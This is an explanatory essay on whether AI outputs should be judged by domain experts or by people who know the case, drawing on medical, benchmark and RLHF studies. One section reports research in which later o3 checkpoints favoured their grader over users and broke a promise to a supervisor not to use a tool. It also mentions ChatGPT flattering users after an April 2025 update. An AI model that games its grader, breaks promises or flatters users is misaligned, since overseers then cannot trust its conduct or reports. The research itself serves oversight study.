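# Should AI outputs be judged by domain experts or by people who know the case?

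## The question and the terms it needs

People judge AI outputs when they rate answers for training, test models before release, and approve or reject what a model produces in daily use. Knowledge of the field helps them judge, and so does knowledge of the particular task, user or patient. Often, different people have these two kinds of knowledge, so whoever sets up the rating, test or approval has to choose whose judgment counts.

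In a hypothetical case, a patient has had high blood pressure at three visits in a row. An AI system working from the medical record recommends a higher dose of the patient's blood pressure drug. A specialist reads the record and confirms that the new dose fits the guideline. The family doctor rejects it because the patient stopped taking the drug two months ago, when the price went up. The higher dose will not help while the patient isn't taking the drug, and the jump in dose could do harm if the patient starts again.

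The specialist has domain expertise, which is general knowledge and skill that apply to any case in a field. The family doctor also has case context, which is knowledge of a particular task, user, patient or codebase, usually built up over time. A domain error, such as a false fact or an unsafe dose, would be wrong in any similar case. If the AI had recommended twice the safe maximum, the specialist would have caught it without meeting the patient. A contextual error, such as the higher dose the AI did recommend, is a plan or answer that is right in general but wrong for this case.

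Contextual error is a term from medical research. Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010), in *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, traced such errors to inattention to a patient's environment, behaviour, economic situation or access to care. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, gave an example very close to the invented one, in which a doctor raises the insulin dose of a patient who cannot afford insulin. They add that these errors rarely show in the medical record. The doctor's note will describe a reasonable response to poor diabetes control and leave out that the patient cannot afford the drug, because the doctor never asked. A reviewer who reads only the record would find nothing wrong.

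The invented patient is not far-fetched. *Association between Medication Non-Adherence and Increases in Hypertension and Type 2 Diabetes* (Gooptu, Taitel and colleagues, 2021) uses US pharmacy data for about two and a half million people on blood pressure drugs. One comparison covers patients on one such drug whose dose changed. Among those on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, the new dose was higher in 59% of fills for patients who had been collecting the drug irregularly, against 37% for patients who had collected it regularly. The data include no blood pressure readings, so any explanation is a guess, but it is plausible that skipped pills lead to high readings and doctors respond by raising the dose.

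Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, apply the term to medical AI outputs that look appropriate on the record but are flawed because context is missing or misunderstood. Their notion extends beyond one patient's circumstances to models that do badly outside the hospital or region that supplied their training data. The border between domain and context depends somewhat on the person. For example, which drugs a clinic's pharmacy stocks is case context to a visiting specialist but common knowledge to anyone who works there.

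### Four possible judges

A person can have domain expertise, knowledge of the case, both or neither, so there are four kinds of judge. The family doctor has both. An outside expert, like the specialist with the record, has domain expertise but knows only the case information they are given. The patient, or a daughter who sorts the patient's pills, knows the case but has no training in the field. A paid rater who sees only the text of the recommendation has neither. A context holder is anyone who knows the case, with or without domain expertise, so the family doctor and the daughter both qualify. Studies do not always include all four kinds. For example, *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared gold, silver and bronze judges of search results and had no grade for someone who knows the case but not the field.

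Real people have a mix of both kinds of knowledge. A treating doctor probably knows less pharmacology than the specialist and certainly knows less about the patient's life than the patient. The doctor may also know less about the case than everyone assumes. In *Communication barriers faced by pharmacists when managing patients with hypertension*, a pharmacist with 35 years' experience describes patients who leave the consultation and only then mention problems they kept from the physician, including that they cannot afford the drug. In that clinic, the family doctor in our example might well have signed the higher dose.

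An expert can also pick up context on the spot. Saul Weiner gives an example in *Contextualizing Care*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit. A woman met the clinical criteria for weight-loss surgery, and a junior doctor rated her a low surgical risk. He mentioned in passing that she looked forward to taking better care of her son. The senior doctor asked her about the son and learned that he was a young man dying of muscular dystrophy and that she lifted him every day. She would not be able to lift anything heavy for 40 days after the operation, so they postponed it. The senior doctor needed to ask only one question, but he might not have asked it without the chance remark, and he needed the patient nearby to answer it.

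### Where the judgments go

The first use is training. In learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, developers build a second model to predict those rankings, and further training makes the first model favour answers with high predicted scores. The raters often don't know the case. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) note in *Position* that OpenAI's researchers used 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3 and warned that the group did not represent the people the model would affect. Users can also provide feedback for training, as when OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a model update in April 2025. A user's rating is a first-party judgment, meaning one made by the person whose request, text or need it is. A contractor's ranking is a third-party judgment, and so is the family doctor's verdict on the dose, however well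 the doctor knows the patient.

Judgments are also used to evaluate models before release. For *EuroExec (2026)*, a set of decision tasks for European executives, two evaluators from the relevant field graded each anonymised answer. The answers ran to about 7,500 words, and grading six of them took around five hours. Each task was self-contained, and the models received no conversation history or files. An outside expert is at little disadvantage on such tasks, because the case has no details outside the task description. But models also have little opportunity to make contextual errors on them, so a good score is weak evidence that a model avoids such errors.

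In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) built an evaluation that does leave room for them. They collected health and money advice from three models of the time and had a language model rate the safety of each answer twice, once for a generic user and once with a particular user's profile. For the most vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the ratings from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. For low-risk users, the ratings stayed level or rose slightly. The researchers did not check these ratings against human ones at any scale, so the size of the drop deserves little weight.

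The remaining use is approving single outputs, as the specialist and the family doctor do in the dose example. A real example is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which lets Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions but not change a treatment plan. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. A licence shows that a reviewer has domain expertise, but not that they know the patient.

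The best judge may differ across the three uses. If a rater's false belief about drug doses gets into the training data, it can affect answers to other people, whereas knowing one patient's finances is of little use for the next patient. But when a doctor approves a single prescription, that patient's finances may be all that matters.

### What it takes to call a judge accurate

Kempermann and colleagues' two sets of ratings differ, but the difference alone does not show which set is closer to the truth. To call one judge more accurate than another, a researcher needs a reference judgment, which is the answer or outcome used to score them both. Studies of this question use three kinds of reference judgment.

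One possible reference is a later outcome. In the 2020 study by Weiner and colleagues, patients at US veterans' clinics audio-recorded their appointments. Trained coders listened for signs that something in the patient's life was getting in the way of treatment, and noted whether the doctor's plan dealt with it. Four to six months later, a coder who did not know whether the plan had been judged to deal with the problem checked whether the problem had eased. For a diabetic patient, any improvement in long-term blood sugar counted. This reference is hard to dispute, but it is noisy. Of the plans that ignored the patient's circumstances, 46% still had a good outcome, and 27% of the plans that took them into account did not. Outcomes also come late, and only for the plan that the patient and doctor followed.

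Checking against a known right answer is quicker. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. It scored participants on multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key. But an answer key reflects the choices of the people who made it. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a much-used mushroom dataset with labels from a field guide. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were. That rule is sensible for someone picking mushrooms to eat, but a judge who correctly says that nobody knows whether one of those mushrooms is edible gets no credit.

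The third kind of reference is the wishes of the person served. The context holder has an obvious advantage in judging whether an output meets them, but researchers do not always let that person do the scoring. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight (2026)* concerns people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the rest to a model. The target is the user's intent, including the parts the user cannot put into words. Even so, an expert evaluates the output, and the stated aim is for users' supervision to approach what expert supervision could achieve.

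The choice of reference can decide the answer before anyone collects data. In the dose example, a researcher who scores against the guideline will find the specialist right. One who scores against the patient's blood pressure six months later will probably find the family doctor right. One who scores against the patient's wishes might find both wrong, since the patient may want a cheaper drug or no drug at all.

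The same thing happens in published designs. In Bowman and colleagues' full experimental scheme, non-experts supervise a model while experts stay out until the end, when they serve "only" as the reference. The scheme treats the experts' evaluation as the upper bound on quality. That suits a study of how far non-experts can get with help, but it could never show that a non-expert is the better judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale (2026)* argues that non-specialists cannot reliably assess specialist answers, such as health advice or the analysis of a geopolitical crisis, and it measures AI judges by their agreement with expert consensus. The claim about non-specialists may well be true, but this measure cannot test it, because it treats the expert consensus as always correct.

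The choice of reference can change a study's result, as an experiment with knee X-rays shows. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge 50 images for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier, and then scored the same decisions against two references. Against the labels in the public image collection, AI help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. Against a panel of one radiologist and two radiologists in training, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant. Part of the problem is that the classifier had learned from labels in the public collection, so a student who followed it into a mistake it shared with those labels would score as correct.

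The second score excludes 23 of the 50 images, which the panel had graded as too uncertain to call. Having fewer images weakens the statistics, which could explain some of the change. But the gain was also not significant when the researchers put the uncertain images back, whether they counted them as healthy or as diseased. The panel is not clearly the better reference either. Before its members conferred, their agreement on healthy versus diseased had a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

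*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters, which can help decide what their judgments should be checked against. Raters may be extending the views of a system's designers, in which case the designers' own labels are the right check and the designers may overrule anyone. They may be giving evidence about some fact, in which case expertise or first-hand knowledge matters. Or they may have authority, so that their verdict settles the matter because of who they are. Coyne has in mind a representative sample of the public for this third role, but a patient deciding whether a drug is worth its price seems to be in a similar position. An expert can tell the patient what the drug does, and the patient can be mistaken about that, but the expert has no further standard to appeal to on whether the benefit is worth the money to this patient.

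### Three positions

The argument for domain experts is that untrained people cannot see many of the errors that matter most, while someone can usually tell an expert the relevant facts of the case. The argument for context holders is that a plan can pass every general test and still be wrong for the person it is meant for, and that much of what context holders know is never written down. The argument for splitting the judgment is that whether the work is sound and whether it fits the case are separate questions, so experts should judge the first and context holders the second. Coyne recommends something close to this for training, with raters chosen separately for each dimension of an answer.

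People disagree about which errors are common and serious in the work that AI systems now produce. They also disagree about whether anyone can write context down well enough for an outside expert to use it, and whether explanations, tools or AI assistance can give a context holder the expertise they lack. Splitting the judgment assumes that soundness and fit can be assessed separately, which may not be true. For example, whether a dose is safe can depend on whether the patient will take it every day. People also dispute whether closeness to a case improves judgment or biases it. A programmer who has maintained a codebase for ten years may be the only person who can see what a change will break, but may also dislike any code written in someone else's style.

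## The case for domain experts

A language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. If an AI system recommends twice the safe dose of a drug, the recommendation will probably still be well written, and the patient's daughter has no reason to doubt it. People who favour domain experts conclude that someone who knows the field has to check the answer. They add that a specialist can learn the relevant facts about a patient in a few minutes, whereas the daughter would need years to learn pharmacology.

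*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* makes this argument at greater length. It comes from Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges from expert standards and so benefits if readers accept the argument. The paper draws on psychological research that found experts and novices notice different things. A novice who reads an AI answer about an illness may react to its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right, separates established treatments from contested ones, and is as confident as the evidence warrants.

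The paper treats experts as reliable on some questions but not all. It follows the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who held that expert intuition works when a field has regularities to learn and people in it get feedback on their judgments. Medical diagnosis arguably meets both conditions, and long-range political forecasting does not. Feedback matters for contextual errors too, because a doctor who never finds out that a patient could not afford the insulin cannot learn from the mistake.

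Supporters also hold that expert standards carry over from one case to the next. Forum AI had senior experts judge the same AI outputs and explain their reasoning, then turned the explanations into written standards. In a test on AI answers about the news, two experts who had not helped write the standards sorted the cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so these standards carried over to new experts and new sources. But recognising a commercial website is much easier than judging medical advice. Agreement was lower on whether a slanted answer leaned left or right, with an alpha of 0.65, just under the company's threshold of 0.67.

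Forum AI also compared its AI judge with two AI agents that had to invent their own standards. On spotting bad sources, its judge agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.79, against 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, for example, the experts counted all commercial content as bad and nobody told the agents to do so.

The best-known evidence that outsiders cannot simply look up the answers is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would get 25%. The researchers paid question writers extra for questions that outsiders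 got wrong, so the gap is partly by design. The leading models overtook the experts on GPQA long ago, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists the hardest part of GPQA as a "legacy" evaluation in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

### What experts look for

Answering exam questions is different from judging someone else's answer. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) studied judging more directly by asking people what they would check. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and five lay users in each field who had once had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person worked through three scenarios, such as choosing a breakfast cereal or giving a hint to a student stuck on an algebra problem. They wrote criteria for a good answer, read three AI answers,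 and then revised or added to their criteria. Five language models did the same.

In the cereal scenario, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. The table gives the average number of criteria per person on five nutrition topics, before and after reading the AI answers.

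| Topic | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Understandable output | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

No lay user wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe, as supporters of experts would predict. The row on follow-up questions is more surprising. Before seeing any answer, the dietitians wanted the AI to ask the person for more information, and they stressed diet history, preferences and state of mind. The lay users thought of this only after reading the answers, and rarely even then. So expertise seems to include knowing which facts about a person are missing, as when the senior doctor in Weiner's example asked about the patient's son.

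The groups were closer in mathematics teaching. Before reading the answers, teachers and lay users both averaged 5.6 criteria about explaining the reasoning, and lay users wrote slightly more than teachers about identifying the student's mistake. With five people per group, small differences mean little. The study also counted criteria and did not test who would catch an error. Because the researchers made up the scenarios, the lay users had no special knowledge of the case and little knowledge of the subject, so the study cannot show how experts compare with people who know the case.

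GPT-4 agreed with domain experts less often than they agreed with each other in one study, though language models might be a cheaper source of expertise. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two AI answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Since random choices would agree half the time, GPT-4's agreement with the experts was roughly half as far above chance as their agreement with each other. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field.

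One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to favour detailed answers, while the psychologists worried that too much detail could confuse or alarm a client.

GPT-4 agreed more with lay users, at 80% in both fields. The researchers suspect this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. If so, a model judge may share lay people's blind spots. But the 2024 study did not test this explanation, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Users' approval can be a poor guide in other ways too, as OpenAI found when its April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people.

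### How OpenAI uses professionals

OpenAI has built two large benchmarks that rely on professionals' judgment. In the first, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals grade finished work. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, come from 44 occupations. The task writers had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two professionals agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time.

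The graders' reasons support the expert position less than the study's design does. When graders preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. A careful lay person could probably have spotted many of these faults, such as a missing file. But these were models from 2025, and the remaining faults in newer models' work may well be harder for a lay person to spot.

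Like EuroExec, GDPval is suited to judging by outside experts, because each prompt contains the full context and Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, the professionals contribute mainly before the scoring begins. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries on a set of 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for scoring the answers. A model then does the scoring. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 applied about 48,000 of these criteria and matched doctors' assessments about as well as doctors matched each other's. GPT-4 did much worse in the 2024 study. GPT-4.1 is a newer model, but it also had the physicians' criteria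 to work from, whereas GPT-4 had to decide what mattered without them.

The successors to these benchmarks use experts in different ways. For *HealthBench Professional*, which covers work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, at least three physicians write and revise the criteria for each example over three phases. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis built a version of GDPval that grades the 220 public tasks automatically, because paid experts were too slow and expensive for continuous testing. *WorkFactory* (2026) includes instructions for a model judge on this version. The judge is to consider correctness, completeness, usability and professional quality, and a submission's claim to be correct "is not proof". These instructions would fit any occupation. Professionals wrote the tasks, but no professional decides which piece of work is better. Patwardhan and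 colleagues had advised against treating their own automated grader as a full substitute for experts.

Better models pose a harder problem for the expert position. The Decoder reports that doctors could improve the answers of September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, the newest models outscored the doctors on HealthBench without this help. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI made the same claim for GPT-5.4 in 2026, even against doctors with unlimited time and web access. A doctor may still recognise a bad answer without being able to write the best one, and several doctors setting criteria together will think of things that one doctor alone would miss. But these results make it less safe to assume that any single expert will improve a model's answer by checking it.

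### Where expert judgment fails

Experts disagree even on simple questions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models answer yes-or-no questions about political texts, such as whether a text concerned fiscal policy. From each of two sets of texts, they then picked the ten with the most agreement among the models and the ten with the least. Five political scientists who specialise in the subjects, two for one set and three for the other, labelled the same texts. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models were divided. Agreement among three doctoral students without that specialism fell similarly. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that specialist knowledge settled the difficult cases.

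Supporters of experts can reply that vague rules cause much of the disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for another set of texts, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the doctoral students rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Forum AI also treats disagreement as a reason to revise its standards. Domain errors are often less open to interpretation than political speeches, and few pharmacologists, for example, would disagree about a dose of twice the safe maximum.

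The reply is good, but it changes the role of experts. Given the same rules, recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, though paid crowd workers did noticeably worse. If a clear rule lets a capable non-specialist or a model do the labelling, an expert's time is better spent writing the rule than applying it thousands of times.

Experts may also fail to check an AI's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. An AI agent did as much of the work as they let it. The data did not record who had left, so the agent had to make up a stand-in for leaving. Left to itself, it built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to make predictions, so the resulting accuracy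 of about 90% or more was meaningless.

Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw without noticing it. Four of the 11 were experts by their own ratings of their experience and skill. Only two people in the study noticed or deliberately avoided the flaw, and both were experts who worked as data scientists. On questions about the work they had just produced, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of the three had handed the whole job to several AI agents and ran out of time before reviewing their work.

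These results look bad for experts, but worse for everyone else. The four people who questioned the agent's work critically when they reviewed it were all experts, including the two who noticed the flaw. An employer can give experts more time and require them to check the work carefully, but a novice who checks carefully may still see nothing wrong. One designer in the study kept reading the agent's output while saying she could not really pick out issues in it.

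More time and a duty to review might not be enough, though. Ma and colleagues also gave participants a flawed analysis to review without AI help. It reported correlations of about -0.005, effectively zero, but treated them as a real negative relationship. None of the 20 participants caught this, experts included, although most caught errors that were visible in the text itself. The sample is too small to estimate how often experts miss such things, but the example shows that someone can know what a correlation is and still not compare the sentence with the number above it.

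Careful checking is also tiring. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks. They also struggled to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI, which is a problem for the idea that experts should concentrate on writing the rules. The team eventually combined the experts' input with the developers' own judgment and scores from a model.

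Experts can be confidently wrong just outside their field. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that this might happen when a problem looks familiar but has different causes. Recognising a false pattern feels the same as recognising a real one, so the expert feels no doubt. Thinking harder does not help, because the expert is reasoning from a wrong picture of the problem. Mars predicts that experts will do worse than novices in such cases, since novices know to be cautious. The paper is theoretical and has no new data, so this prediction is untested. Mars cites earlier research in which surgeons leaned towards intervening in cases that other doctors would have managed more conservatively.

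One remedy is to match experts closely to the work. For GDPval, OpenAI chose graders from the same occupation as the task, and Forum AI gives candidates trial cases before they join a panel. But matching works only if whoever assigns the work can tell what kind of problem it is. In the invented blood pressure case, the problem looks pharmacological from the record but is actually the price of the drug, so a second specialist with the same record would probably also approve the higher dose.

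## The case for those who know the case

The patient's daughter could have stopped the higher dose without knowing any pharmacology, because she sorts the pills and knows that this drug ran out two months ago. People who favour context holders think many errors in AI outputs are like this one, easy to spot but only for someone close to the case. Their oldest argument comes from economics and is about who should make decisions when knowledge is spread among many people.

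### Knowledge that is costly to pass on

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the choice between planning an economy centrally and leaving the planning to many separate people depends on which makes fuller use of what people know. He accepted that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. But he argued that an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty, and that almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has.

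These circumstances keep changing, and the people nearby find out first. A central office would need their reports as statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that matter. Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on such knowledge should be left to the "man on the spot", or at least involve his active cooperation.

A medical record has much the same weakness as Hayek's statistics, and it also goes out of date. Even a thorough record from three months ago would mislead the specialist, because the price has gone up since.

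Local facts alone are not enough, so Hayek's argument assumes that the man on the spot can also get the outside information he needs. In a market, prices provide much of it. A manufacturer who uses tin needs to know that tin has become more expensive, but not why. The daughter has no equally convenient signal of whether a dose is safe, though a warning on the packet comes close.

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, turned Hayek's argument into a rule about who should decide. They assume that people decide better when they have the relevant knowledge. An organisation can either pass the knowledge to whoever decides or pass the decision to whoever has the knowledge. If the knowledge is hard to pass on, moving the decision is usually better. They count knowledge as passed on only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on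 it, so buying a physics book does not count as acquiring the knowledge in it.

This gives context holders an answer to the claim that a specialist can learn the relevant facts about a patient in a few minutes. Jensen and Meckling point out that somebody has to know beforehand which facts will matter. It takes seconds to say that the patient stopped taking the drug, but a family doctor who doesn't know that this fact is crucial has to pass on everything that might matter, including the patient's finances, work, family and habits, and the specialist has to absorb it all. Any estimate of how long the specialist needs should include that time. The family doctor learned most of this with no extra effort while treating the patient.

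The rule does not always favour people who know the case, though. Jensen and Meckling count scientific knowledge as hard to pass on too, and the daughter would need years to learn pharmacology. When both kinds of knowledge are hard to pass on, who should judge depends on the work. An outside accountant needs little context to check a tax calculation that comes with all the figures, but would need a lot to judge whether a letter will offend the client's brother.

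The rule also depends on whoever gets the decision using it well. People with the right to decide may serve their own interests, which Jensen and Meckling call the control problem. A patient who judges their own prescription has good reason to take care, since they will live with the result, but someone who clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer has little reason to think about the other people who will use the retrained model. So the economic argument seems stronger for approving single outputs than for training.

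### The person served as a source of the answer

Some questions about an output have no answer until someone says what they want. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) use this point in *Human-AI Complementarity* to explain why people should keep judging AI outputs even if AI systems become better judges overall. They write that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about human preferences.

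That comparison was between people and AI systems, but the same reasoning applies between one person and another. If someone types "mercury" into a search engine, only that person knows whether they meant the planet or the metal, and neither an astronomer nor a chemist can tell from their expertise. Similarly, only a patient knows whether a drug is worth its price to them, so the patient is a source of the right answer as well as a judge of it.

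One objection is that people are often wrong about what they want. They choose in a hurry, change their minds and regret things. An old friend, or an AI system with enough data, might predict someone's considered choice better than that person's first reaction does. But the only way to check the prediction is to ask the person, perhaps after they have had time to think. This is a strong reason to use the person's own judgment as the reference, though a weaker reason to treat every click as correct.

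The argument does not extend to facts that the person cannot check. A patient may want a drug that lowers blood pressure, but that does not help them tell whether a particular drug does. An answer can please someone and still fail by their own standard if they wanted the truth and the answer is false.

Jain and colleagues also found that facts are hard to check. Paid online raters, who could search the web, judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. The raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI checker with a search engine. People did better only where the AI's confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where it was lowest, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

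Using the raters' majority verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the raters search results and quoted evidence raised it further, to 91.3%. When the raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to accept the verdict even when it was wrong. In a later round, with raters who had more practice, the evidence no longer helped.

These raters had not asked Gemini the questions, so the experiment does not test context holders. But having asked a question rarely helps much in checking the answer's facts, since people usually ask because they do not know. Unaided human judgment may also add little on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining human and AI judgments added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of items. The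 argument from preferences therefore gives little reason to have context holders check facts. For that, they need some other advantage, such as knowing the patient's circumstances.

### Training a model to please its grader

Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever its grader scores highly. The choice between grading by experts and grading by users therefore matters only when they want different things. If an expert grader likes thorough answers and the user wants a short one, for example, training will push the model towards longer answers than the user wants. Those who favor grading by people who know the case conclude that the people a model serves should do at least some of the grading.

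*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested a related and more worrying possibility, that a model would follow its grader even when it had learned that users or developers wanted something else. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

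To test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or users', the researchers made the two conflict. Teaching it only what the grader likes would not have been enough, because a model that follows users' preferences might also comply if it treats the grader's preferences as evidence of what users like. The researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If a model follows the grader, its quotation marks should switch when the grader's supposed preference does. The researchers measured how far the model follows the grader over users by the size of this switch, converted to log-odds so that rates near 0% or 100% would be comparable with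 others.

The researchers did the same with two other points of coding style. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, whatever it was set against. When the documents set users against leadership, or either against the law, the results changed much less over training. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

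Another test measured broken promises, which, unlike quotation marks, can do harm. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

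| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is good evidence that training can make a model satisfy its grader against the interests of the people it is supposed to serve. It is much weaker evidence about who the grader should be, because the grader in the documents was an automated program and no version of the experiment compared experts with users. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

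A developer might hope to avoid the problem by training a model to care about users, regardless of who grades it. Højmark and colleagues did something like this with another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to check that their method worked. The model moved towards users, but on three of the four main tests it still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that this training was too light to overcome the model's existing habits, so the result does not show that the approach would fail.

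The argument from training can also count against letting users judge. A model that learns to please users may flatter them, as ChatGPT did after OpenAI's April 2025 update, or tell them false things they like to hear. Højmark and colleagues note that a model trained with a flawed grader pursues what looks correct instead of what is correct. Users are flawed graders of facts, but outside experts can't reliably judge what suits a particular user, so the argument favours users mainly on questions about their own wishes and circumstances.

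### Replies to patients at Dartmouth

Clinicians who answer messages from their own patients have domain expertise and also know the case, so their replies might show what AI drafts miss. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) uses 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural US health system. But about 144,000 of those exchanges were training data, and the researchers scored AI drafts on only 700 messages.

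For 300 of these messages, they compared the drafts with the replies the patients had received. For another 300, they used replies by four paid nurses, who worked from the message and a summary of the patient's record. The last 100 messages were partly synthetic, with replies by a paid doctor. The models also received only the message and a summary, which listed the patient's age range, gender, active problems, recent visits and drugs.

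The study used a language model to estimate how much editing each draft needed, rather than having clinicians edit the drafts. The model looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft and counted what the clinician would have had to add or delete. Scores ranged from 0, if the draft and the reply had nothing in common, to 1, if the draft needed no editing. Small models averaged between 0.09 and 0.15, depending on the method, against the replies that patients had received. The researchers tested large models only on the synthetic messages, where the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26.

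Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that drafts did worse on real replies than on the synthetic set partly because clinicians drew on knowledge scattered through the record system that the models never saw. They also blame the clinicians' hurried and messy replies. Their results give little support to the first explanation. The paid nurses had no more information about the patients than the models did, so if missing knowledge were the main problem, the drafts should have matched the nurses' replies much better than the clinicians'. The drafts scored between 0.09 and 0.14 against the nurses' replies, about the same as against the clinicians'.

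The drafts' content differed from that of the clinicians' replies in a more specific way. A model classified the content, and the table shows how many replies contained each kind. The last column averages drafts by three small models without special training or instructions.

| Content | Replies patients received | Paid nurses | Paid doctor, synthetic messages | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 5% | 23% | 79% | 2% |
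| Questions about drugs | 2% | 9% | 79% | 5% |
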